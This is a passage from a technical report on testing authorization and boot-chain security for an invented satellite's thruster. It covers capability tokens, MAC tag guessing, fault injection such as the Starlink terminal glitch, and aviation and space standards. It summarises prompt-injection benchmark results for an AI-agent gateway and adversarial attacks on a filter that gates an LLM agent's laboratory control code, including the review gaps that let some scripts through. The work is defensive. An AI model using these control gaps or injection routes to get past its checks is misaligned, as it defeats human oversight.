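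Das's sample code for satellite transmissions comes with 77 tests that follow a similar rule. Every refusal must produce the expected error code and leave the count of simulated transmissions at zero, and every valid request must produce exactly one transmission. The suite changes each important field of a command in turn, including the beam, frequency, power class and duration. It also includes three fixed examples for checking that code written in other programming languages computes the same hashes. Matching hashes matter if different teams write the ground software and the executor.

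Evidence about the valve has to come from a probe that the executor doesn't control. A faulty executor could log a refusal and open the valve anyway, which Das calls a violation of the draft. A current probe shows whether the electronics sent current to open the valve, and a gas-flow sensor shows whether it moved. The testers should use both, since a leaking valve passes gas without any current.

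If a test passes whenever a bad token produces no current, an executor with an unplugged cable would pass it too. Testers should therefore send a valid token before and after each bad one and check that each valid token produces a single 50-second pulse.

Two of the tests need many attempts because the fault can occur only within a very short time. If the executor takes 5 milliseconds to save its record of a used token, a reset at a random moment in the 50-second burn sequence would hit that write only about once in 10,000 tries. The test equipment should therefore detect the write and cut the power at chosen points during it. To test simultaneous use, the engineers can build a version of the executor that pauses between checking a token and marking it as used, which makes a fault much easier to trigger.

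The more dangerous failure in the encoding test is for two different commands to produce the same digest. If the software hashed the number 50,000 without its unit, a token for 50,000 milliseconds would also match a command for 50,000 seconds, or almost 14 hours.

### Guessing a 32-bit tag

Designers sometimes shorten a MAC tag to save space on a slow link. An attacker without the key can then try to guess it. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the chance in its recommendation for a common type of MAC: a random guess at a tag of *n* bits succeeds once in 2ⁿ tries. For 32 bits:

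possible tags = 2³² ≈ 4.29 billion

at 1,000 attempts a second: 4.29 billion ÷ 1,000 ≈ 4.29 million seconds ≈ 50 days

at three attempts a minute: 4.29 billion ÷ 3 ≈ 1.43 billion minutes ≈ 2,700 years

These are average times for independent guesses, such as a random tag on a new command each time. An attacker who works through every possible tag for one fixed command needs half as long on average, about 25 days or 1,360 years. At 1,000 attempts a second, the attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding within the first day.

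A tag long enough to resist guessing over the radio can be far too short against a compromised program on the satellite, which can guess much faster. A token with 64 bytes of fields and a 4-byte tag takes 0.057 seconds to send at 9,600 bit/s. An attacker with one ground station and four ten-minute passes a day could make about 42,000 guesses a day, and would need about 280 years on average to guess a valid tag. Each guess would also have to pass the link's authentication. The onboard program bypasses the link, uses a faster data bus, and can guess at any time of day. It may also be able to read the executor's replies.

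Each added bit doubles the attacker's work. With a 64-bit tag, a program making 1,000 attempts a second would need about 585 million years, and the four extra bytes take only 3 milliseconds to send at 9,600 bit/s. NIST considers 64 bits or more sufficient for most uses. It allows shorter tags only after a careful risk analysis and with a limit on failed checks, using this rule:

tag length ≥ log₂(failed checks allowed ÷ acceptable risk)

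In NIST's example, a system retires its key after 1,024 failed checks, and its users accept a one-in-a-million risk of a forgery. This requires a tag of at least 30 bits, so a 32-bit tag would be long enough. But on a satellite, a hostile program could cause 1,024 failures in about a second, and nobody could use the key after that.

A longer tag makes that limit unnecessary. A program that guessed 1,000 times a second for 15 years would make about 470 billion attempts. At the same one-in-a-million risk, the rule gives a tag length of 59 bits, so a 64-bit tag is enough even if the executor never retires the key. Attempts against every executor that shares the key count toward the total, which is another reason to give each executor its own key.

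### Lockouts that block valid commands

A milder limit pauses the actuator instead of retiring the key. In ARIA, the unflown prototype, three refusals freeze an actuator for 60 seconds and raise an alert. This limits guessing to about three attempts a minute. However, a hostile program could presumably keep a thruster frozen by sending three bad commands every minute, which might block a valid burn to avoid a collision.

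The attacker could trigger the freeze by replaying old genuine tokens as well as by forging new ones, and SPARTA lists denial of service among the uses of replay attacks. It also describes a threat in which an attacker exploits the spacecraft's own fault management. SPARTA's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* therefore has designers check whether an adversary could deliberately trigger any fault response and gain from the result.

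With a long tag, the executor doesn't need to freeze anything to defend against guessing. It can log failures and alert the ground. If the wiring or operating system reliably identifies the sender, the executor can block only that sender. It should not rely on a name written in the message, because a hostile program could write the planner's name and lock out the planner.

Bad tokens can also use up processing time. The AgentCap gateway took about 80 microseconds to verify a token, so 1,000 bad tokens a second would occupy a similar computer for 8% of its time. On a processor ten times slower, they would occupy 80%. An eleventh test should flood the executor with bad tokens as fast as the bus allows and check whether a valid token still opens the valve on time.

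### AgentCap's trials with misled models

The bench tests show how an executor handles known faults, but not how often an attacker can mislead an AI into making a harmful request that the policy allows. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured this for AgentCap with two collections of prompt-injection attacks. AgentDojo supplied 949 cases in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and InjecAgent supplied 1,054. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 attempted every case with and without AgentCap.

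| Attacks and model | Attacks that succeeded: without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack: without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

AgentCap greatly reduced successful attacks in every setting, but it also blocked some legitimate work. On tasks with no attack, completion fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. For a satellite, refusals at that rate could mean missed observations, so a project needs to measure them as carefully as attacks.

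Some of the remaining successful attacks on GPT-4o only required the model to write a misleading answer, which a check on tool calls can't stop. In others, the attacker supplied an argument that the policy didn't protect, or the false value came through a data field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The researchers had finalized each policy before the runs, so the same gaps were presumably there when they tested GPT-5.4. Its results of zero successful attacks may therefore be due as much to the model as to the policy, and they don't show that the policy was complete.

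Each figure comes from a single run, with no estimate of how much it would vary. The researchers also wrote the policies from the benchmarks' tool and task descriptions, whereas a spacecraft team would have to write its policy for situations nobody has listed.

In smaller controlled scenarios, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, and both attempts to combine forbidden permissions. Another 593 software tests covered issuing, delegation, revocation and logging. None of this tests the researchers' assumption that an attacker can't forge a signature or get around the gateway.

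The researchers' policy analyser also found the opposite kind of error. In a sample customer-service policy, no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because a prerequisite conflicted with a rule against combining permissions. On a satellite, a similar conflict could make an approved manoeuvre impossible, and engineers would want to find it before launch.

### An authorisation gate for a trapped-ion laboratory

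*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 experiment that came closer to spacecraft hardware. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran programs for a trapped-ion apparatus, which holds charged atoms in electric fields and controls them with lasers. A filter between the agent and the equipment requires a single-use token for the exact contents of every call.

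To decide whether to issue a token, the filter runs the agent's script in a simulator on a separate computer. It compares every simulated hardware operation with the limits the operator set for each device. If the script uses a device without a listed limit, or the simulation gives no clear result, the filter blocks the call until a person reviews it. Operations that could cause irreversible damage always need a token from a person.

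The researchers designed the filter for an agent that makes mistakes but isn't malicious. They then dropped that assumption and attacked the filter with 1,932 scripts and about 250 tests of its internal parts. A language model or a person wrote each script and recorded the expected outcome in advance. The attacks ran on a second laboratory's live control hardware, with no feedback from trapped ions.

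Nobody could use a token twice, transfer it to another tool or use it in two calls at once. Approval of a script did not carry over to a modified version, and the attackers could not forge or erase the log. According to Wang and colleagues, the filter also rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including those that did so gradually over repeated operations. It approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in a control set.

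Some adversarial scripts still got approval. The researchers regard several kinds as the operator's responsibility, such as scripts for devices missing from the configuration, or old approvals that nobody cancelled after tightening a limit. They acknowledge three gaps in the system itself: the code screening can't recognise every forbidden operation, the simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices, and a separate file-scanning path can run code outside the review. The weak point was therefore the review that decides whether to issue a token, because a script wrongly approved there receives a genuine token.

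The filter passed every legitimate script because it applies fixed limits to a simulated record, with no language model involved in the decision. A script that stays within those limits and uses familiar commands should therefore pass every time. The researchers plan to replace their list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code, which they expect will reject some legitimate scripts.

### From the laboratory to the spacecraft

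The rules for reuse, transfer and simultaneous use apply directly to spacecraft, because they work the same way whether a token controls a laser or a valve. A spacecraft team can also use Wang and colleagues' test method, writing down each expected outcome before the test and mixing legitimate commands with bad ones.

Their simulated review would cover much less of a spacecraft's work. The simulator gives each measurement a fixed result and follows only one path through the script, so the researchers can vouch only for scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements taken during the run. Their calibration routines met that condition, and a burn with a fixed start and duration would too. Attitude control would not, because every wheel command depends on the latest sensor readings. A satellite would also need enough computing power to run the simulation and an accurate simulator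 of its own devices.

The laboratory had better isolation than many satellites. Its agent could communicate only with the filter, over a restricted channel, whereas a program on an ordinary cFS software bus can send messages to every other component. People were also available to decide unclear cases and cancel old approvals. A satellite's operators may have to wait hours for the next pass, so the executor should automatically reject approvals issued under an earlier version of the limits.

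Neither AgentCap's trials nor the laboratory attacks included radiation errors or a power failure during token use. Mistakes in orbit are also harder to repair. The laboratory can load new ions if someone switches off the trap's electric field and the old ones escape, but nobody can refill the satellite's tank.

### What fuzzing, proofs and hardware trials establish

Fuzzing tests a program automatically by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and looking for faults. *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Systems in Space* (2024) cites a case study that found bugs in the firmware of three satellites this way. The code that decodes a token is an obvious target because it has to read an attacker's bytes before it can check the signature. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) recommends fuzzing command decoders before flight, along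 with targeted tests of invalid input.

NASA's CryptoLib, which protects radio links for cFS spacecraft, has had a fault of the kind fuzzing often finds. NIST's *CVE-2025-64096* (2025) records a missing length check that allowed a remote attacker to corrupt memory. The developers fixed it in version 1.4.2. Fuzzing is less likely to catch a wrong decision that doesn't crash the program. *CVE-2025-46673* (2025), in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes an earlier CryptoLib fault of this sort, in which the software used a link's security settings without checking that they were in an operational state. This could have let an attacker bypass the link's protection. To detect such a fault in an executor, a fuzzer needs a rule to test against, such as "no valve current without an accepted token".

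Testers can also vary timing and mode changes. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) did this with small drones, using flight logs to find failures such as departures from the planned path. In one case, a drone flew jerkily after crossing a boundary because outside control resumed with an old target. A satellite's executor might also resume an old command after leaving safe mode, so testers should retry each token after every mode change.

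Protocol verification works on a mathematical model instead of the running software. An engineer describes each step of the protocol to a program such as Tamarin or ProVerif, along with an attacker who can intercept, change and send messages. The engineer then states a property, which for the thruster could be that every valve opening follows a token issued for that exact command and that no two openings use the same token. Tamarin can construct either a proof or an example of an attack, as *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) explains, although its search may not finish. *PRA-TLS* (2026) notes that the result holds for any number of sessions running at once, which testing cannot establish.

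The proof holds only under the model's assumptions. Tamarin normally treats cryptography as perfect, so it would verify the thruster protocol even if the tags had only 32 bits. The proof covers a reset during use only if the engineer has included it as a step. *Sound Verification of Security Protocols* (2022) points out that the model is far more abstract than the real protocol, with no automatic formal link between them, and proposes a way to extend properties proved in Tamarin to the code. Without such a link, a sound protocol can still have a faulty implementation, as happened with CryptoLib.

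*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of ground test. Software-in-the-loop trials simulate everything. Processor-in-the-loop trials run the flight software on the processing hardware but still simulate the sensors and actuators. Hardware-in-the-loop trials add real devices. Only these trials can show that the valve stayed shut, but they cover only the cases that the testers try on one set of equipment. *Space Cybersecurity Testbed* (2025) offers seven attributes for describing which systems, threats and defences a test set-up can represent. A team could use them to state, for example, that its bench included the real valve but not the radio.

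### What 3,000 failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attacks and none succeeds. If each attack had a probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no success would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%, or about 0.1%

So the result would be unlikely if the true success rate were above about 0.1%. The same formula gives an upper bound of 0.32% for GPT-5.4's zero in 949 AgentDojo cases, and 28% for AgentCap's nine refused delegation attempts.

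Even these bounds are too low if the trials aren't independent. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases use only 17 different user tasks. If the cases are treated as independent, the bound is 0.28%. In the extreme case where all attacks on the same task succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 17 trials and the bound rises to 16%. Repeating an identical test on software that always responds the same way provides no new evidence.

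The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. A real attacker looks for attacks the testers left out, and the formula doesn't estimate how likely those are to work.

A forgery success rate of 0.1% would be far too high against an attacker inside the satellite, who could make 1,000 attempts a second and succeed once a second on average. A 12-bit tag has about a 48% chance of surviving 3,000 random guesses, yet an onboard program making 1,000 guesses a second would find it in about four seconds. Engineers should therefore judge a tag by its length and use tests to find mistakes in the code.

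ARIA's 715 "security and service" checks can't be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed. Applying the same calculation to them would give a bound of 0.42%, but that number would be meaningless because the checks are not independent attacks drawn from a larger population. The developer, dsremo, chose each one to examine a particular feature, and some test services instead of security. The checks are useful for detecting whether a later change breaks something that used to work.

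The checks are also not an outside assessment, though dsremo invites other people to try to forge a capability token, and ARIA's design reserves at least 10% of the pre-flight schedule for adversarial testing. A buyer would learn more from a report by someone who had seriously tried to forge a token than from another hundred checks by the same author.

In the Internet-Draft on satellite transmissions, Das proposes four things that a team should be able to show from the logs of a working system or a hardware-in-the-loop trial, rather than a count of tests. The table adapts them to the invented satellite's thruster.

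| Das's measure for transmissions | Equivalent for the thruster |
|---|---|
| Every activation of a service-link or user-terminal transmitter has a used token | Every valve opening matches one used token |
| A wrong beam or satellite leads to a refusal, never to a retry that skips the check | A token for another thruster leads to a refusal, with no second route to the valve |
| After a route change, messages forwarded between satellites carry a new epoch number | After a change of mission phase, burn tokens carry the new phase number |
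| Payload and data-bus paths can't switch on a transmitter that the main check would have refused | The camera computer and data bus can't open the valve without the executor |

The first measure is particularly useful because engineers can keep checking it in orbit. If the current sensor records 41 valve openings and the executor records 40 used tokens, something has opened the valve without a token. The sensor's record must not come from the executor, because a command that bypasses the executor would be missing from the executor's log.

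Logs alone can't establish the fourth measure. If nobody has tried to open the valve from the camera computer, the log will look the same whether that path is closed or open. The engineers have to trace the wiring and send a command along every path they find. Das's own 77 tests don't meet the standard yet either, because they simulate the transmitters inside the test program, and the draft calls for logs from a working system or real hardware.

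## Testing the boot chain against tampering

Engineers testing the executor assume that it runs the code its designers approved and that only the approved policy program can use the issuing key. The boot chain has to ensure both, so engineers need to attack it too, on the same model of hardware that will fly.

### The test sequence

Testers need several boards with a test root key, because the hardware accepts a root key only once and a version counter can only increase. They also need two altered copies of every file. One copy keeps its old signature, which no longer matches, so verified boot should reject it. The testers re-sign the other copy with the test key, as an attacker with a stolen signing key would. Verified boot accepts that copy, and only the sealed key can stop it from gaining authority.

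A team that tests only with broken signatures never tests the sealing. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* states that sealing works well in its design only alongside some form of verified boot, so a project needs test results for both. Testing the policy computer's four stages and the six kinds of AI file, with two copies of each, takes 20 starts. The AI computer and the executor need the same tests on their own stages.

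| Test | What should run | Keys | What the ground should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage with a broken signature | An approved backup or the recovery software | Available to the backup, locked in recovery | The stage that failed and the image that started instead |
| Stage altered and signed again | The altered stage | Issuing key locked | A register value other than 664, and a log that identifies the stage |
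| AI file with a broken signature | An approved copy, or no AI | Available only with an approved copy | The file that failed |
| AI file altered and signed again | The AI with the altered file | Planner's key locked, or the issuing key if the file is the command policy | The altered file's hash |
| Older signed version | The current version | Available to the current version | A refusal: version below the minimum |
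| Genuine configuration file from another computer | Recovery software, or a start without authority | Locked | The wrong file's hash |
| Power cut during start-up | A complete approved image at the next start | Available after that start | A record of the interrupted attempt |
| Wrong hash sent to the TPM | The approved software | Locked | A register value other than 664 |
| Altered measurement log | The approved software | Available | A log that doesn't reproduce the signed register value |
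| Old attestation report sent for a new nonce | No change onboard | No change | A rejected report, after which operators sign no new permissions |
| File changed between its check and its use | The copy that the computer checked | Available | The approved hash, which a memory dump confirms |

To show that a key is locked, the testers should ask the TPM for a signature and try to use the result. They also need a valid boot before and after each attack, as in the token tests.

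The executor has no sealed key. If an attacker alters its token-checking keys and signs the file again, the executor starts normally and opens the valve for the attacker's tokens. Protection therefore depends on how well the developers guard their signing key. If the executor uses DICE, its attestation key changes with its software, so operators can at least notice the change at the next contact.

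Testers should alter the model weights at the beginning, middle and end of the file, since a faulty hashing program might read only part of it. They should also combine separately approved files, such as one model's weights with another model's prompt, because each file is genuine but the two may not have been tested together.

The Aerospace Corporation says the boot policy must block revoked images as well as old versions. After an update, the invented satellite's storage may still hold the encrypted key package that opens at 664, the value for version 1. The testers should therefore disable the version check on one board, start version 1, and confirm that the executors reject tokens made with the old key.

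Cutting power at random moments is not enough for the power test. The Aerospace Corporation warns that an attacker can craft a sequence of writes that leaves an image partly programmed but still able to run. The testers should also build such images and check that the boot loader rejects them.

The check-to-use test needs a device that imitates the storage chip and supplies the approved file on the first read and an altered file on the second. A sound design reads the file once, then hashes and runs that same copy. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *DICE*, call it crucial that the first code jumps to the copy in memory it has just authenticated.

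If the computer reads the file twice, the altered version runs while the register still ends at 664. The keys unlock and the attestation report looks normal, so testers can detect the failure only by checking the memory contents. Testers should also try to change the copy in memory from another device, because some devices can write to memory without going through the processor.

### Making the processor skip a check

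An attacker with access to the hardware can also use fault injection, which means briefly changing a chip's supply voltage, its clock or the electromagnetic field around it so that it makes a mistake. A signature check should stop the boot if the signature is bad, but a well-timed fault can make the processor skip the instruction to stop and run the unsigned code. The checking program remains correct, so an engineer who inspects it afterwards finds nothing wrong.

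One defence is to make the same check twice. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 skips a single check, and each attempt takes 12 seconds. An attacker succeeds after about 3.3 hours on average. If the attacker needs two separate faults to skip both checks, the chance falls to one in a million and the average time rises to 139 days. But one longer disturbance might affect both checks, and then the second would add little protection.

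On the invented satellite, skipping the signature check would not by itself unlock the issuing key, because the boot ROM would still measure the altered boot loader. If a fault made the boot ROM skip that measurement too, the register would stay at 0, and the altered loader could send the TPM the approved hashes and unlock the key. In a DICE chip, a fault might instead stop the hardware from blocking access to the device secret. A laboratory should target each step separately and then together.

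### The Starlink terminal

*Glitched on Earth by Humans* (Wouters, 2022) showed that voltage disturbances could bypass the signature check in the boot ROM of a Starlink terminal, the dish that customers install at home. Wouters, a researcher at KU Leuven, had physical access to the terminal and had taken it apart. Fortune (2022) put the cost of the homemade device used in the attack at $25.

The attack let Wouters run any program on the terminal, even though the terminal used verified boot and its boot ROM included defences against fault injection. An update cannot replace code in a boot ROM, and Wouters called the compromise unfixable. He concluded that defences against fault injection are only as good as their fault model, meaning the designers' assumptions about which errors can occur in the chip.

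The attack was slow and unreliable. It allowed one attempt per boot, every 12 seconds, and took many hours to succeed. SpaceX's security team still reproduced it. A short laboratory test could easily miss a weakness like this. If one attempt in 1,500 succeeded, or about one every five hours, a one-hour test would have an 82% chance of missing it.

Starlink called the work technically impressive and said it was the first attack of its kind that it knew of on its system. It said the attack required invasive physical access, could not be carried out over the internet or a local network, and did not directly affect satellites, and that a compromised terminal could not use this flaw to exploit other terminals or satellites. The claims about satellites rest on the difficulty of reaching them, so they aren't evidence that the satellites' boot code would resist the same attack. Wouters considered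 the terminal well designed and said that full control of one did not immediately lead to a scalable attack.

Starlink assumes that attackers will eventually get into some terminals, so it limits what each one can do. For example, a terminal can request a change to its own network path but not to another terminal's. Inside a spacecraft, capability tokens similarly limit the damage a computer can do if its boot chain has failed.

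SpaceX has continued to support outside research. In *Diving into Starlink's User Terminal*, Ramponi (2023) thanked a member of the company's security team for a test dish. Deccan Herald later reported that SpaceX offered up to $100,000 for finding flaws in Starlink. At the time, researchers had identified 43 flaws, and recent payments averaged about $914. These figures are evidence of outside scrutiny, but not of how many flaws remain.

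### When someone can reach a spacecraft

For most spacecraft, physical access ends at launch. Thummala and colleagues see no realistic way to attach probes or swap boards after that. Four periods still matter:

- **Manufacture.** Someone at a factory could load a root key before the customer does, or alter a chip or board. The customer should load its own key early and confirm that the hardware refuses another.
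- **Integration.** Engineers connect test equipment and leave debug ports open while they assemble the satellite. The Aerospace Corporation lists programming stations and stores of "golden images" among the places where attackers can insert code.
- **Launch preparation.** Fewer people touch the spacecraft, but it may wait for weeks with external connectors attached. A final inspection and attestation report should follow the last access.
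- **In-orbit servicing.** A visiting spacecraft that can replace hardware can also tamper with it. Thummala and colleagues note that servicing missions may one day make hardware changes possible at scale, so a satellite with a service port needs fresh checks after each visit.

A voltage disturbance lasts only a moment, so to affect a satellite after launch, the attacker must leave altered software behind, steal a key or attach a device that repeats the disturbance at every start. Wouters built his attack into a small circuit board for the terminal. A similar board added to a satellite might leave the measurements looking normal, so inspectors need photographs of the approved boards as well as an attestation report.

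Attackers can also study a spare board on the ground for years while a matching board is in orbit. Wouters extracted the terminal's boot ROM and fuse contents after bypassing the check. In The Aerospace Corporation's design, reading out a root key does no harm because that key is public. Secret keys need to differ between spacecraft, or one captured spare could compromise a fleet.

Designers should also ask whether any onboard program can change the processor's voltage or clock. A compromised power controller might be able to disturb the policy computer without anyone touching it.

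### Why radiation tests and attack tests can't replace each other

A particle and an attacker can both make a processor skip an instruction, but particles arrive at random, while an attacker chooses the moment and can try again. Suppose the decisive part of a signature check takes one microsecond, and a radiation beam causes one error per second somewhere in the chip. The processor restarts every 12 seconds for an hour, so it makes the decision 300 times:

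time spent on the decision = 300 × 0.000001 s = 0.0003 s

expected errors during the decision = 0.0003 s × 1 error/s = 0.0003

At that rate, the beam would have to run for about 3,300 hours to produce one expected error during the decision. An attacker with good timing could target all 300 decisions in the first hour. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a chip can pass a long radiation test and still be easy to attack.

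Some protection against radiation also works less well against an attacker. If a particle disturbs one of three processors, the other two can outvote it, but a dip in a shared power supply may disturb all three in the same way, so the wrong result passes the vote. The Aerospace Corporation adds that an attacker can exploit error correction to conceal gradual changes in memory. Telemetry should therefore include the number of corrections the hardware makes.

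An attack test is poor evidence of radiation tolerance. A chip that resists every attempt to skip its signature check might still fail after a year in orbit. A few hours of voltage disturbances on a new chip don't reproduce years of accumulated radiation, which can slowly change how transistors behave. They also don't show whether a particle could trigger a destructive short circuit.

### What a proof of boot code covers

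Tests can cover only some of the inputs boot code might receive. Tao and colleagues instead wrote the first two layers of DICE in a language that supports machine-checked proofs about programs. They proved that the code follows the DICE specification and has no memory errors such as buffer overflows. They also proved that secrets do not flow directly to its outputs and do not affect the sequence of instructions it runs or its pattern of memory access.

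Their tools then generated ordinary C code, which they ran on an STM32H753ZI microcontroller. The verified code differed little or not at all from an unverified version in size or start-up time. Memory use and speed are therefore weak reasons to reject such code, at least on similar chips.

A proof is particularly valuable for the earliest stages because mistakes there are hard to fix, especially on a satellite, which the operator can't recall. Tao and colleagues explain that even updating the layer after the boot ROM changes the device's identity and invalidates its certificates, which may force a manufacturer to recall devices.

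The proof covers an attacker who can take over later firmware, change stored files and interfere with the reset line. It excludes fault injection and supply-chain attacks. Any proof about program code assumes that the processor executes the instructions as written. Wouters's attack violated that assumption, so verified code in the terminal's boot ROM would not necessarily have stopped him.

The proof also rests on components that the researchers trusted without verifying:

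- the compiler that turns the C code into machine code, unless the project uses a verified one
- the tools that checked the proof
- the chip-specific functions for reading the device secret and blocking access to it
- the drivers and the boot loader around the verified code
- the manufacturer's system for issuing certificates only to genuine devices.

This list also applies to any spacecraft project that adopts the code. The project should test that access to the secret is blocked on its own chip and review who can issue certificates. It also needs separate evidence for the operating system, the flight software and the AI files, because the proof doesn't cover them.

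In a 2024 talk, Mihalcea discussed extending this work to the DICE Protection Environment, a proposed component that keeps DICE secrets away from the software that uses them. He suggested that formal modelling could help find problems in the specification, which was still in progress. He also asked whether current tools can produce verified code that people can still read and maintain. This matters for a mission that must patch its software for 15 years, because each change to verified code needs a new proof.

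### What other industries ask for

Aviation has the most developed process for vehicles. RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe publish matching documents. DO-326 describes the security process, and DO-356 the methods for carrying it out. Many references still cite DO-326A, but EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) replaced its European version, and RTCA sells the matching DO-326B. DO-356A is still in use, and RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 216 Aeronautical Information Systems Security* (2026) projects its successor for March 2029.

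The rules that refer to these documents change more slowly. *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, accepts DO-326A as one way to show compliance. EASA's website still listed that edition in July 2026, when *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) announced clarifications for users of DO-326B and DO-356A. A manufacturer therefore has to agree with its regulator on which edition to use.

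The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general security rule in August 2024 to reduce its reliance on special conditions for individual aircraft. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency had not yet submitted a final rule for approval. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, found that the FAA's current and proposed certification processes matched all the key practices the report identified. The report compared procedures, so it doesn't show how well any particular aircraft would resist an attack.

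For road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers security engineering from design to retirement. The manufacturer compiles a "cybersecurity case", an argument with evidence that the vehicle or component is secure enough. For cryptographic modules such as TPMs, the US standard FIPS 140-3 (2019) sets four security levels, and accredited laboratories test products against them. The highest level includes protection against fault injection. But validating a TPM doesn't show that the measurements the processor sends it are correct.

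Space has fewer settled requirements. Bailey (2025) wrote that standards and governance for space cybersecurity lagged behind the threats. On 24 July, IEEE (2026) published IEEE 3536-2026, a standard that sets out a process for designing secure components. IEEE's *P3536* describes how engineers start from a mission failure, trace the components and attacks that could cause it, and derive technical requirements. For the invented satellite, if the failure is an unauthorised burn that empties the tank, one requirement could be that the issuing key stays locked after any change to the command policy.

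IEEE P3349 is meant to define security controls for the spacecraft, the ground system and the links between them, but it isn't a published standard. IEEE approved the project in February 2023, and IEEE's *Standard for Space System Cybersecurity* still lists it as active. A supplier that claims "compliance with P3349" should say which draft it used.

Two other space documents are more general. ISO's *Space systems* (2024) covers how to manage security engineering but excludes detailed cybersecurity requirements. NIST offers its report IR 8270 to commercial satellite operators as an informative reference, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NIST IR 8270 document addresses cybersecurity risk management for commercial satellite*.

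| Field | Evidence the rules or guidance ask for | What a spacecraft buyer must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, under EASA's guidance | Analysis, robustness tests, inspections and reviews, with adversary-style tests "when necessary" | Whether the boot chain needs adversary-style tests |
| Road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434 | Threat analysis and a cybersecurity case | Which boot protections and tests to require |
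| Cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3 | Independent laboratory tests at a stated level | Whether the rest of the computer uses the module correctly |
| Space, IEEE 3536-2026 | Technical requirements traced to mission failures | Which results count as a pass |
| Space, SPARTA | Specific requirements for each boot stage | Who checks compliance |

SPARTA is the most specific of these about boot chains, but no laboratory tests compliance with it. It requires algorithms from an approved US government set and says no certification process for this exists. A spacecraft buyer can combine SPARTA's requirements with aviation's adversary-style tests and the independent laboratory testing used for cryptographic modules.

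### An evidence list for the reviewer

The reviewer should receive the raw logs and test images, and should repeat a few tests that the developer did not choose. Any result in the last column is a reason to reject the boot chain until the developer corrects the fault and repeats the affected tests. The reviewer should also reject the boot chain if evidence is missing.

| Evidence | Accept if | Reject if |
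|---|---|---|
| Hardware record | Test and flight boards have the same chip revision and boot ROM | The results come only from a different development board |
| Root key | The customer loaded it, and the hardware refuses a second key | The flight board contains a test key or accepts another key |
| File list | It covers every program, configuration file and AI file loaded at start-up | The computer loads a file that no stage checks |
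| Broken signatures | No altered file runs, and valid starts before and after succeed | Any altered file runs |
| Altered files signed again | The relevant sealed key stays locked, and the developer shows how it protects the executor's signing key | An altered policy computer or AI system can use its key |
| Old versions | The boot loader refuses them, and executors reject their old issuing keys | An old version regains authority |
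| Power cuts | Every test ends in a complete approved image or working recovery software | A partial image runs, or the computer can't recover |
| Attestation | The ground rejects old reports and mismatched logs, and operators then withhold new permissions | The ground accepts either one, or operators have no procedure for a bad report |
| Check-to-use test | The code in memory matches the file that the computer measured | The computer checks one copy and runs another |
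| Fault injection | An independent laboratory targeted every critical step, reported its methods and number of attempts, and gained no unauthorised access | A fault gives altered code authority, or the developer offers only a radiation test |
| Radiation | Tests cover the same processor, fuses and cryptographic hardware for the planned mission | The developer offers only an attack test or a temperature rating |
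| Formal proof, if claimed | It names the exact code and its assumptions, and other evidence supports those assumptions | The flight code differs from the verified code |
| Custody | Photographs, seals and attestation reports agree at every handover | Someone had unrecorded access and nobody inspected the hardware afterwards |
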